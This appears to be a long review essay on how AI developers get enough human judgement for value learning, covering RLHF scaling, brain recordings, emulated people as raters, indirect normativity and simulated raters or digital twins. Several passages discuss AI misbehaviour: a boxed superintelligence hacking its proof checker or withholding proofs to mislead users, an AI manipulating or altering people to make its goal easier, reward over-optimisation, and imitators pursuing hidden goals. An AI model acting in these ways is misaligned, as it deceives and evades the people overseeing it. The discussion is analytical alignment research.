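Here w is the rate at which the trained model beats the starting model, n is the number of comparisons, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The larger b is, the faster the method improves. A gain of 10 at 20,000 comparisons and of 1,000 at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230.

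The projection also assumes that the offline curve keeps its shape from 200,000 comparisons to a billion, which is 5,000 times beyond the data. The formula further assumes that both methods would eventually win every time. If offline RLHF levelled off at a win rate of 80%, no number of offline comparisons could match a better method, and a ratio between the two would be meaningless. The projection is still a reason to run a larger experiment.

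A bigger problem for anyone who wants to save human time is that a simulated rater, not people, made the study's 200,000 choices. The rater was a reward model built on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn its scores into a probability, then chose at random according to that probability. The model being trained used the same formula, so its assumptions about how the rater made mistakes were correct from the start. Real raters get tired, and they disagree with one another in ways that a single set of scores cannot capture.

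The query rule may also pick comparisons that people find hard. A person could easily hesitate between "positive" and "Neutral", but the simulator takes no longer on hard cases. If the rule's choices lowered a human rater's accuracy from 84% to 70%, a tenfold gain could shrink to roughly threefold.

The same simulator then judged the final test by comparing answers to 1,000 prompts not used in training. The win rate therefore measures how well Gemma learned the simulator's preferences. If the simulator overrates confident answers, a model that had learned to sound confident would win more often, and the results would not reveal the problem.

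Asghari and colleagues defend the simulator on the grounds that Gemini is far larger than Gemma, so the simulator's choices are too complex for the smaller model to represent fully. This is a fair point, because a simpler simulator would have made the task too easy, but complex preferences can still differ from human ones. The study shows that a good algorithm can learn a consistent rater's preferences from a tenth of the comparisons. A trial with paid raters is needed to show whether it would save the same share of human hours.

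Such a trial would also have delays that the simulator did not. The method waits for 64 verdicts before each update, so a million comparisons would require 15,625 rounds, one after another. At five minutes a round, with 64 people always on duty, that would take 54 days. If each verdict took two hours, as a careful review of a program might, it would take more than three and a half years. Larger batches would shorten the wait, but the questions would be less up to date.

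If the tenfold gain did carry over to people, it would save a developer as much as a 90% cut in raters' pay. At the ordinary rate, a job that takes a million offline comparisons would cost about $260,000 in wages instead of $2.6 million. This would make it harder for emulated people to compete on price, though their operators could use the same algorithm to choose questions for them.

### Whether more feedback keeps helping

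All this assumes that extra feedback improves the final system. Asghari and colleagues acknowledge a contrary result in *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), which they describe as showing that current RLHF gains little even from a substantial increase in preference data. Hou, Du and colleagues trained more than 20 models with between 9 and 200 billion parameters.

But in that experiment Hou and colleagues increased the number of prompts used to train the language model and kept the reward model the same. With more than 200,000 prompts, the reward model's scores kept rising throughout training, but results on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. Larger language models also gained less. The average improvement was 4.4% for the smallest and 1.9% for the largest.

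The reward model itself did improve when Hou and colleagues gave it more data. They trained it on solutions to as many as 11,000 mathematics questions, and its ability to pick out good solutions rose almost linearly with the number of questions. For a training set of a given size, having more questions helped more than having more solutions per question. They recommend collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model, and a moderate number of good prompts for the language model.

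These results don't show whether more human judgement is useful, because a mathematics question has a right answer that nobody needs to judge. On a test of more general preferences, training with a smaller reward model gave better results than training with a larger one. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model had fitted the noise in its data.

Asghari and colleagues reply that how a developer collects comparisons affects how much it gains from collecting more. The details of Hou and colleagues' experiment support this. Hou and colleagues used a fixed reward model, which fell out of date as the language model changed. Fresh comparisons of the language model's current answers should correct the reward model's errors before the language model learns to exploit them.

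The reply is plausible, but the two teams measured success differently. Hou and colleagues checked their models against tests with known answers, which is how they discovered that the reward was rising without much improvement in quality. Asghari and colleagues tested their reward model against the simulator, so they could not have detected a gap between the simulator and people.

Another result suggests that developers may run short of good prompts before they run short of answers. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a method for selecting training prompts. When the researchers raised the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50%, performance became noticeably worse, which they took as a sign that high-quality prompts are scarce. Asghari and colleagues' rule chooses among answers to a given prompt, and they leave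 the choice of prompts to future work.

### Recording the rater's brain

Even a well-chosen comparison yields only a single click. A recording of the rater's brain might show more, such as which sentence made her uneasy or how close she came to choosing the other answer. The limit of roughly 10 bits a second applies to behaviour. Much brain activity never affects behaviour, so recordings could in principle exceed that limit.

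In *WBE and DRL*, the essayist Gwern proposes this approach as a middle way between whole brain emulation and deep reinforcement learning, and credits a commentator called starspawn0 with identifying it. Researchers would show the same images to many people, record their brain activity, and train a neural network to produce similar patterns. The network would learn what human brains have in common without copying any one person's brain.

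He expects recordings to be most useful where people find it hard to give explicit labels, such as for moral judgements or feelings of safety and fairness. His examples include models that learned from people's eye movements and from electrical activity measured at the scalp. He admits that the results aren't necessarily the best on any task, and suspects that a simpler method with more ordinary data usually does better.

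*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) treats brain data as a form of process supervision, which means training a model on the steps that lead to an answer as well as on the answer. It sets the standard that brain recordings must either reveal something that behaviour cannot or provide more bits per dollar than behaviour does.

Mineault and colleagues compiled the speeds at which researchers had extracted information from human brains. Implanted electrodes reached up to about 13 bits a second for speech. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow from outside the skull, reached about 7 bits a second for text. Scalp electrodes reached 1.3 bits a second for free spelling by ordinary methods. The highest figure, nearly 17 bits a second, came from using scalp electrodes to record the brain's responses to flickering symbols, but Mineault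 and colleagues consider that technique less relevant to training AI systems.

Seven bits a second is about 25,000 an hour, while someone comparing chatbot answers supplies 4.4 an hour. But the tasks used to measure these speeds mostly involved spelling, speech, moving a cursor or identifying pictures. They show how well a computer can recover a word or an image, and a healthy person could have told the experimenter much of that information. These figures don't measure how many bits an hour a scanner could obtain about someone's values.

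The cost of recording brain activity is another obstacle. An fMRI scanner needs its own room, trained staff and a supply of coolant, and implanted electrodes require surgery. The signals are noisy, so Mineault and colleagues recommend recording a few people for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds. One project has recorded volunteers watching about 50 hours of the television series *Friends*.

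In the most relevant test that Mineault and colleagues cite, another team trained language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions and found no benefit. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data. That is possible, but almost any failure could be explained the same way.

Recent experiments with language have had better results. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports training speech models on the brain responses of several people who heard the same recordings. Using what the listeners had in common reduced the fMRI data needed to model a new person's responses reliably to a fifth. If the same reduction applied to judgements of value, a task that required 50 hours in a scanner would require 10.

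*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) found that training on fMRI, which is slow but needs no surgery, improved predictions of the fast signals that electrodes record from the surface of the brain. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers deliberately made language models worse at matching brain recordings. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models whose match the researchers had preserved. These experiments suggest that brain data contain something useful about language. But a model can predict how a listener's brain responds to a story without having learned whether she approves of what the characters did.

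A model trained on recordings could also fail in situations that the recordings don't cover. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion of a plan to emulate human brains, considered training a very large model to predict brain activity instead of words. Lisa Thiergart, a researcher who had written about brain emulation, thought that existing models or their successors would be big enough, and that the hard part would be collecting enough good recordings. But she feared that training might produce a model that matched a brain's inputs and outputs while working differently inside. Such a model could behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.

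This would matter most when the model had to judge something new. A model trained on recordings of people comparing chatbot answers might learn to predict their reactions to more chatbot answers, but learn little about how they would judge a proposal to redesign a city's water supply. Another participant thought that imitating brain activity would be slightly better than imitating words, because the recordings contain more evidence about the process that produces the words, but he agreed that the model could easily generalise wrongly. He preferred to measure the physical structure that produces the activity, since researchers could then work out how a brain would respond to a new situation without relying on that situation's resemblance to old ones.

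## The view that emulated people could supply the judgement

Better algorithms get more out of each hour of a rater's time, but people still have to work those hours. Emulated people, running on computers, could work them instead. An operator would scan one person's brain, then pay for computing whenever they wanted that person's judgement. Few writers have argued for exactly this. Most who write about emulated people want them for other jobs, such as research, so anyone who wants the case for employing them as raters has to piece it together.

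### The argument and where it could fail

1. Developers cannot get enough human judgement to teach AI systems what people value.
2. More judgement would improve what the systems learn.
3. An emulation judges as its original would, meaning the person whose brain the operator scanned.
4. The operator can copy an emulation, pause it, reset it to an earlier state and perhaps run it faster than a living brain.
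5. The supply of judgement therefore grows with computing power instead of with working hours.

People who reject the conclusion disagree about where the argument fails:

| Step | How an opponent might attack it |
|---|---|
| Human judgement is scarce | Well-chosen questions need fewer answers, and trained models of people may already supply the rest |
| More judgement would help | The AI may be going wrong for another reason, such as evidence that fits several goals equally well |
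| An emulation judges as its original would | The scan or the brain model may miss something that affects judgement |
| An operator can copy, pause, reset and speed up an emulation | Copies may only repeat what the person has already said, and it may be wrong to treat an emulated person this way |
| Supply grows with computing power | The computing may cost more than a living rater's wage, and emulations may come too late to be of use |

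If every step holds, the supply of judgement becomes very large. At five minutes a comparison, 1,000 emulations running around the clock at the speed of a living brain would make 288,000 comparisons a day. A million comparisons, about 40 years' work for one living person, would take them three and a half days. Each verdict would be no more informative than a living rater's, so the gain would come entirely from the extra hours worked.

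Running emulations faster would shorten the wait for a single verdict, which copying them does not do. If emulations ran 100 times as fast as living reviewers, a two-hour review would take 72 seconds. A million reviews, in rounds of 64, would take 13 days instead of more than three and a half years.

### Emulated people as raters

Rating chatbot answers is a kind of remote work. Contractors read text on a screen and press a button, and they may never meet the developer. Karnofsky (2021), in *Digital people would be an even bigger deal*, expects simulated people to be extraordinarily productive, because someone could copy them and run them at different speeds. His *Digital People FAQ* adds that they could do most remote work without a body or a realistic office. A simple virtual computer would be enough for answering emails and writing memos, and so also for choosing between two answers.

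The essay *Digital people could make AI safer* comes closest to proposing emulations as raters. It argues that digital people would be much cheaper to consult than living ones, so it would be easier to keep a person involved while an AI is being developed. It also argues that we could trust their judgement as much as any human's. The essay concedes that living people could do much of the same work at greater expense, so its case depends on how much digital people would cost to consult, which nobody yet knows.

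*Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky* imagines a digital version of Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, running millions of clever tests on a new model. This would supply judgement on the scale that developers want, but the digital Yudkowsky would be a simulated rater, a language model working from information about him. The essay's author often asks language models to comment on drafts as Yudkowsky would, and finds that the answers lack the unusual insight Yudkowsky often shows. An emulation that worked at all ought to preserve that insight. Beyond remarks like these, there seems to be hardly any literature on emulations as a source of training data.

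The case for emulated raters is stronger for slow judgements than for quick ones. A developer can already buy a five-minute comparison for about $2.60 in wages, but nobody can buy millions of deliberative judgements. A thousand emulations working at ordinary speed could review 100,000 changes to a program in 200 hours, or a little over eight days, spending two hours on each.

Resetting the emulation would help too. A living reviewer gets tired, and a bad morning may affect her judgement in the afternoon. An operator could start the emulation from the same rested state for every review, though it would then lose whatever it had learned from previous reviews.

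A developer could partly check whether an emulation judges as the original person would by giving both the same questions. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the emulation should agree with the person about as often as she would repeat her own answers a month later. But the check works only for questions she has time to answer, and the developer wants the emulation mainly for questions she doesn't have time for. Even if the two agreed on a thousand short comparisons, they might still disagree in the fourth hour of a difficult review.

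In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, says we roughly understand how human minds work, or at least know the signs that something is seriously wrong with one. He adds that even when they fail, they usually fail in human ways. A supervisor might therefore notice that an emulated reviewer had become careless or obsessive, as she would with a living colleague. This is reassuring only if the emulation works like a human brain, and Sandberg acknowledges that many people worry it might not.

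A person also keeps changing after being scanned. Someone scanned at 30 may think differently about privacy or parenthood at 40, while an emulation that the operator resets every morning will keep the opinions that person held at 30. The operator could tell it the news, but that would not give it ten years of experience. A developer who wanted current judgements from many kinds of people would have to scan many people and repeat the scans over time.

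### An emulated person whose verdict defines the goal

An AI could also take its goal from an emulation of a person without anyone ever running the emulation. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gives a precise version of this idea. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's name for describing to an AI how to find the right goal instead of stating the goal.

*Superintelligence 21* summarises Bostrom's account, in which the emulated person is a "virtual human", the simplest program that fits the data about a real human. The AI's goal is whatever this virtual human would finally report as his values.

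The definition would make the virtual person's verdict a definite fact about a particular program even if nobody had worked it out, just as the digit in the 10¹⁰⁰th place of pi is definite though nobody knows it. The AI would have to estimate the verdict from whatever evidence it could find, including the virtual person's diaries, the scan, people's answers, and everything it knows about psychology. In RLHF, by contrast, people's answers train the reward model directly.

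Suppose the AI is considering whether to drain a marsh and build houses on it. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the virtual person would favour the houses, which would make draining the marsh worth +10. There is a 20% chance that he would consider the marsh irreplaceable, and then draining it would be worth −100. Leaving the marsh alone is worth 0 either way. The expected value of draining it is

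0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12

so the AI leaves the marsh alone, even though the virtual person would probably approve of the houses. If it could find out his verdict first, it would build only when he approved, and the expected value would rise to 0.8 × 10 = 8. The AI therefore has a reason to learn more about him before it does anything drastic.

The definition also removes one reason for an AI to manipulate people. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) warn in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that a machine programmed to satisfy people's preferences might alter their brains so that they wanted whatever was easiest to provide. An AI would gain nothing by doing this if its goal depended on data collected years earlier, because changing living people would not change what the virtual person would have said.

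But the simplest program may not be the right one. According to a machine-written abstract of Christiano's *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), if the universe follows simple laws, the best description of a person's behaviour may essentially be a description of the universe. It would include the person somewhere but wouldn't describe him separately, and the definition requires a separate description in order to place him in new surroundings. The abstract also describes a case in which a more powerful agent is simulating the person. That agent could alter his surroundings without his noticing, and so control the answers that are supposed to reveal his values.

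Even if the definition picked out the right person, his deliberation could go badly. He would have more time and power than anyone has ever had, with only copies of himself for company, and he might go mad or come to want things that would have horrified him at the start. He would probably wonder what the AI was doing while it waited for his verdict, and he might use his computers to predict its actions. If those predictions influenced him, the AI would have a reason to act in ways that led him to choose an easy goal for it to achieve.

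*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that Christiano's proposal assumes consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong, and suggests that people may choose this view because it is the easiest to teach a computer. The virtual person might conclude that some acts are wrong whatever their outcomes, but he would still have to express that conclusion as a score for outcomes.

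Christiano didn't think the proposal was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that an AI could pursue without obviously terrible consequences. The proposal would reduce the number of questions people have to answer, but the outcome would depend heavily on one person and one set of data. The AI might also be unable to estimate the verdict well without running the virtual person in detail, which would raise the same moral questions as running any other emulation.

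Christiano later described a less ambitious arrangement, which *Superintelligence 21* also covers. An AI called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Arthur needs no final statement of Hugh's values. But Arthur can be no wiser than Hugh about which actions are good, so in chess it would play the moves that Hugh thought best.

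Emulated raters would suit this arrangement well. Hugh has time to consider only a few actions at length, but an emulation of him could consider thousands and give Arthur real ratings to learn from. The ratings would still reflect only Hugh's opinions. One member of the reading group suggested asking a broad range of people for their approval through mobile phones. Another replied that the answers would depend on how the AI phrased its questions, and that most people wouldn't understand the complicated ones.

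### Emulated people as researchers

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan by a researcher known as davidad to produce human emulations before 2040, for reasons that have little to do with labels. The discussion's organiser says there seem to be only two ways to make the arrival of powerful AI go well, which are to slow down AI in general or to speed up research on keeping it safe. Emulation might offer a third, since the safety researchers could be run at a higher speed. OpenAI had proposed building an automated researcher for similar reasons, but the organiser thinks we would have better grounds for trusting an emulation of a human than a language model.

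Using emulated people as researchers would ease the shortage of judgement only indirectly. They might invent a method that needs less human feedback, or find that feedback was never the main problem. They would not have to produce millions of judgements, and living colleagues could check their proofs and repeat their experiments.

However, emulated people would need to remember what they had done. According to the discussion, an early emulation might be unable to form new memories, like the famous patient H.M., if its software failed to reproduce plasticity, the changes in the brain's connections that underlie learning. Such an emulation might still manage a five-minute comparison, particularly if its operator planned to reset it afterwards anyway. It would probably struggle with a two-hour review, and it could not complete a research project.

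### Whether aligning an AI with someone means emulating her

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) goes further than any of these proposals. Wyeth suspects that the only way to get a more intelligent agent to reliably pursue what a person wants is to emulate her, which he calls uploading.

His starting point is that the method plausibly works for at least some people. If someone scanned his brain and ran the emulation faster than the original, he thinks, the emulation would be the more capable of the two and would still care about him. He divides the wider hypothesis into two claims, each with a weak and a strong version:

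| Claim | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original | An emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original |
| Upload necessity | In practice, it is very hard to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person except around an emulation of her | No successor can be perfectly aligned with a person unless it is an emulation of her |

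Wyeth is confident of weak sufficiency. He believes that strong sufficiency is approximately true of some people but not others, and admits that torture could probably turn any emulation against its original. He also expects an emulation and its original to diverge, so the emulation would have to keep studying the original to understand her current goals.

One reader said that his values had changed over ten years, and that a copy running much faster would diverge from him sooner. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse changes in their values. The reader thought this was mostly a tautology, because people judge the changes by the values they now hold. He seems right, and an AI that served the emulation's new values would be little comfort to the original person, who would still hold the old ones.

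An emulation used as a rater needs different qualities from the ones Wyeth is looking for. It has to reach the same verdicts as its original would, including on matters that have nothing to do with her, but it doesn't have to care about her. An emulation that cared about its original but had poor judgement would satisfy weak sufficiency and be useless for training.

The necessity claim bears more directly on value learning. Wyeth's example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI helps a person pursue a goal that only she knows and has to infer it as they work. He argues that to predict her preferences across a vast range of tasks, the AI would need an increasingly accurate model of her, until the model amounted to an emulation. The emulation could leave out details like how she bends her wrist when flossing. He thinks a person's values may be roughly as complex as her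 mind, in which case evaluating them exactly would pretty much require running the mind.

If he is right, a small reward model could not be a reliable guide to everything a person values, however many comparisons it was trained on. It would have to become a model of the person, so the ordinary method could succeed only by arriving at emulation too. That would greatly strengthen the case for starting with a scan.

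But the evidence that alignment requires uploading is thin. Wyeth knows of no airtight mathematical argument for or against this, and would like to see a theorem showing that an aligned agent must contain a model of the person it serves. Part of his case is that many clever people have looked for another plan for alignment and he has never seen a convincing one. But we would also expect this if another plan were possible but hard to find.

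He considers several apparent counterexamples. Parents care about their children without being copies of them, but he replies that parents also shape their children's values and have detailed mental models of them. He thinks close friends support his view, because friendship seems to depend on how well each can simulate the other. He finds altruists a harder case, because two people who both want to reduce suffering and care little about themselves might be well aligned without either emulating the other. He accepts this as a possible counterexample, but suspects that each would build a slightly different ideal world.

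People could also get useful work from a superintelligent AI that was not aligned with anyone. They would lock it in a secure computer, give it theorems to prove and check the proofs with trusted software. Wyeth grants that this might work in principle, but the AI could hack the checker or withhold proofs to mislead its users. Less formal tasks would be even harder to handle this way, since no program can check whether advice is wise.

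One reader pointed out that any powerful program pursuing a goal would build accurate models of the people it dealt with, whether or not it was aligned with them, just as a swindler may understand his victim. Wyeth agreed that such a model is not enough, and said that an aligned program would have to use it as a core part of making decisions. This reply clarifies his claim but gives no further reason to believe it.

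Another reader suggested that there may be correct ways of turning vague wishes into definite preferences, which a particular person might be unable or unwilling to discover. An emulation of her would have the same limitations, and a different kind of AI might serve her better. Wyeth replied that his plan requires only some emulations to work out what they ought to want, or to build something that can. A developer collecting judgements from an emulation would still get the person's blind spots along with her good sense.

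### The alien actress

Without the technology to scan a brain in enough detail, Wyeth would train a model to imitate the person and hope that it came to simulate her. He calls the result an emulation too. The main objection comes from Yudkowsky, who compares such a model to an alien actress. He argues that the actress must be smarter than the person to predict what that person will do.

The objection depends on the difference between producing behaviour and predicting it. If a woman writes a ten-word message and has five plausible choices for each word, she could have written nearly ten million different messages. A perfect simulation of her, run once, would almost certainly produce a different message from the one she wrote. The usual way to score an imitator is therefore by the probability it gave to her actual words, and a simulation would have to run a huge number of times to estimate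 that probability.

Predicting one word at a time doesn't remove the difficulty, because the imitator then has to work out which states of mind could have led to the words so far, and most runs of a simulation would have begun with different words. Training therefore rewards an imitator for being cleverer than the woman it imitates. It may produce a system that imitates her convincingly in familiar situations but pursues different goals, or makes bad predictions, in new ones.

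Wyeth considers the argument sound and bases his answer on it. If the information given to the imitator completely determined what the woman would do next, a single run of a simulation would predict it, and being cleverer would bring no advantage. He therefore proposes giving the imitator detailed recordings of her brain activity and other bodily signals. If a recording came from the moment of choice, the imitator could detect her choice instead of predicting it, so the recordings would become more and more out of date as training went on.

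He also insists on starting with an untrained model, because a large language model might already be smarter than the woman in some respects, and training it to imitate her would not remove those abilities. Even if a new model went wrong, it would be unlikely to start off much more intelligent than she is.

The proposed solution may bring back the original problem, because as the recordings get older, they become less useful for predicting what the woman will do next, and an imitator that is good at guessing gains an advantage again. Wyeth has to hope that the model will already have settled on simulating her by then. He says the biggest obstacle is that the data must include everything in the outside world that affects her. If she changes her mind because of a phone call that is missing from the data, the imitator has to predict the caller too.

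One reader was sceptical because machine learning systems have long performed poorly in situations unlike their training data. Wyeth thinks researchers are making rapid progress on that problem, and would rather face it than the philosophical puzzles that other plans would have to solve. An emulation built from a faithful scan would largely avoid the actress objection, because its makers would copy the process that produces the woman's choices instead of rewarding a model for predicting them. The objection still applies to a simulated rater that has learned only from people's past judgements.

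## The view that trained models of people already supply it

Emulated people do not exist yet, but a developer can already use a language model to pick the better of two answers for about a cent, at any hour and in any quantity. On this view, models have largely ended the shortage of judgement, so there is no need to wait for emulations. Whether this is right depends on how closely the models' choices match the ones people would have made.

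A developer can replace human raters with a model that either applies written principles or predicts what a particular person or group would say.

### Judging by written principles

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced the first method in 2022 and called it Constitutional AI. The "constitution" is a list of principles in ordinary English, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. Training goes like this:

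1. A language model answers prompts that people have designed to provoke harmful answers.
2. The developer shows the model one of the principles and asks it to criticise its own answer and rewrite it. This can happen several times, with different principles.
3. The developer trains a model to produce the rewritten answers straight away.
4. The new model writes two answers to each of many prompts. A language model acting as judge reads both answers along with a principle, and picks the one that fits it better.
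5. A reward model learns from these verdicts, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

Suppose a man asks how to read his wife's messages without her knowing. One answer explains how, and the other declines and suggests that he talk to her. Under the principle, the judge should prefer the answer that shows more respect for people outside the conversation. If the judge gives the second answer a probability of 95%, the reward model can learn from that probability as well as from the choice, whereas a human rater's click doesn't show how close the decision was.

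In the original version, the AI judge replaced people only on questions of harm. People still compared answers for helpfulness, and they also wrote the principles. A page or two of text replaced tens of thousands of human comparisons, but the judge had to interpret that text, and its interpretation depended on its own training.

More specific instructions leave less to interpret. A model can take a detailed list of criteria, like the ones the former copywriter wrote for Mercor, and check any number of new answers against it in seconds.

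The leading companies don't publish how much of the judging they now leave to models, but what they pay firms like Mercor shows that they still rely on people too. If the copywriter's project was typical, people now spend much of their time setting the standard that models apply.

### Predicting what a rater would say

A simulated rater is meant to answer as people would, even when they are wrong, whereas a judge that applies principles is meant to answer correctly. Google DeepMind's test of active learning used a simulated rater trained on a large body of human feedback, but a developer can also make one just by giving a language model suitable instructions.

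*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes how to do this for an individual evaluator. The language model receives examples of her past judgements, along with data on how she used the rating screen and the reasons she gave afterwards. For each new pair of answers, the model first predicts whether she would have a preference and, if so, which answer she would prefer. Nobody has to retrain the model, because it works from the examples in its instructions.

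Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, simulated a group of raters so that researchers could try out training methods without paying for human feedback every time. They made 13 simulated raters by giving different instructions to several OpenAI models. For training, they reversed a quarter of the verdicts at random to imitate the inconsistency of real people. An experiment that would have cost $3,150 and taken days with crowd workers cost $70 and took hours.

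Without the random reversals, the simulated raters agreed with the majority of three crowd workers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a further crowd worker. One simulated rater therefore predicted the majority's opinion about as well as one more person did, at a twenty-fifth of the price. These were 2023 models, and current ones may well do better.

The simulated experiments were also a good guide to which methods would work well with human feedback. Dubois and colleagues ranked 11 systems by how often their answers beat those of a reference model, first in simulation and then with human feedback and human judges. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. Among only the systems the team had trained itself, the correlation was 0.94.

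Simulated feedback did less well as a substitute for human feedback in training. Human judges preferred the starting model's answers to the reference model's 44% of the time. Reinforcement learning on human feedback raised this to 55%. Using feedback from a single GPT-4 rater, which made few random errors, raised it to 50%, a little over half of the improvement from human feedback. Using the deliberately inconsistent group of raters resulted in 43%, no better than the starting model.

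A consistent rater trains a better model, but the inconsistent raters are useful to researchers because they reproduced a problem called over-optimisation. With human feedback, training the model to get higher scores from the reward model improved its answers for a while and then made them worse. With the single GPT-4 rater, the answers seemed to keep improving, so a researcher would have concluded that the training could safely go on for much longer. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent verdicts make the reward model less accurate, which gives the model being trained more errors to exploit.

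Others have used simulated raters for more delicate work. *PanicToCalm* (2025) describes a counselling system for people having panic attacks, for which GPT-4o supplied the preferences. GPT-4o's choices matched the majority of three experts on 88% of 50 pairs. But the experts agreed only moderately with one another, and with so few pairs the true rate of agreement between GPT-4o and the majority could easily be below 80%.

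### A rater with a rule to follow

Researchers who train simulated robots often use a much cruder substitute for people, which they call a synthetic labeller. It picks whichever of two clips scores higher under a hand-written reward, and contains no model of a person.

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple, 2024) compared this substitute with a crowd. The team trained a simulated walking figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority's choice became the label. Each system learned from 1,000 pairs, in ten rounds of 100.

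After the first round, the crowd's labels gave better results than the synthetic ones on all three tasks. The figure was still moving more or less at random, and people could easily see which clip was less bad. Over the full ten rounds the two sources were about equal until the last, after which the synthetic labels pulled ahead. These scores show how well the systems did after that point, as a share of what a system achieved when it learned directly from the hand-written reward:

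| Task | Crowd's labels | Synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walking | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Running | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide a system once its behaviour is close to what they want. That is plausible, since the remaining differences are small. But the researchers measured success with the same hand-written reward that produced the synthetic labels. If the crowd preferred a slightly different way of standing from the one that reward favoured, the system trained on its feedback would have scored lower for learning that preference.

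The crowd made at least one real mistake. Metcalf and colleagues show an example of walking in which both of the figure's feet leave the ground, which makes it running. A consistent rater with a clear standard would have caught this. But nobody has a hand-written rule for what people value, so a simulated rater has to get its standard from somewhere else.

### Copying particular people

AlpacaFarm's raters predicted what most people would say, but some uses of value learning need predictions about particular people or groups. An assistant that serves one person should know what that person wants, and a developer who cares about minorities needs raters who disagree with the majority where those minorities do.

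In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also answered surveys, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model what each participant had said, leaving out their answers to the test questions, and told it to answer those questions as the participant would. They have since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

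The participants answered the questions again two weeks later, and their agreement with themselves is a reasonable ceiling for any simulation. The main test used the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about politics, religion, family and similar subjects:

| Source of the prediction | Answers matching the person's own |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
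| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations did well for two hours of talk, scoring 92% as accurate as the person's own second attempt. Always guessing the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale, so it is fairer to say that the simulation closed two thirds of the gap between such guessing and the person's own consistency.

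The interview transcripts contained direct answers to about one test question in ten, and information from which the model could infer an answer to about four in ten. Most of the benefit also came from a small amount of material, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

The simulations predicted people's choices poorly in economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29, slightly more than the 0.28 from guessing the average choice for everybody. People who repeated the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The model's choices were too close to the ones that would earn the most money. A rater built from an interview may therefore reproduce what someone says about generosity without accurately predicting how generous she is.

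The simulated people's answers also varied only 87% as much as real people's, and they followed political ideology more closely. It was therefore easier to guess a simulated conservative's other opinions than a real conservative's.

### Whether the model knows the person or the average

Social scientists call a model of a particular person a digital twin. The most widely used public collection, Twin-2K-500, contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions. Its makers reported that their twins predicted people's answers with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again.

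In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited many of the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The researchers scored each prediction by how close it was to the person's answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 would score 0.833.

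Asking each person about 145 minutes of questions added almost nothing to the accuracy of the predictions. Twins given all of a person's earlier answers scored 0.748 on average. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and one given no information about the person scored 0.734. Answering at random scored 0.629.

The twins did somewhat better at ranking people, for example at predicting who would trust a hiring algorithm more than others. The correlation between twins and people averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the model with demographic facts. Peng and colleagues liken 0.20 to the correlation between height and intelligence.

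They also found several consistent distortions. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Predictions were better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The twins reproduced the result of a well-known experiment on defaults, in which people tend to keep the option already chosen for them, but not that of a new experiment on the same effect, probably because they had learned the well-known result from published work.

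Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can be so accurate while capturing so little about the person it simulates. They built a predictor that gave everyone the average answer to each question. In their reconstruction of the original Twin-2K-500 test, this predictor scored 75.6 out of 100 and the twins scored 72.7, while people who answered the questions a second time scored 81.6. The average answer also beat the simulations in the three other datasets they examined.

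They then looked only at how each person's answer differed from the average. Because people in Twin-2K-500 had answered some questions twice, the researchers could separate lasting differences from random ones. About 61% of the variation was lasting, and nearly all of that was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while the person's own earlier answer recovered 58%.

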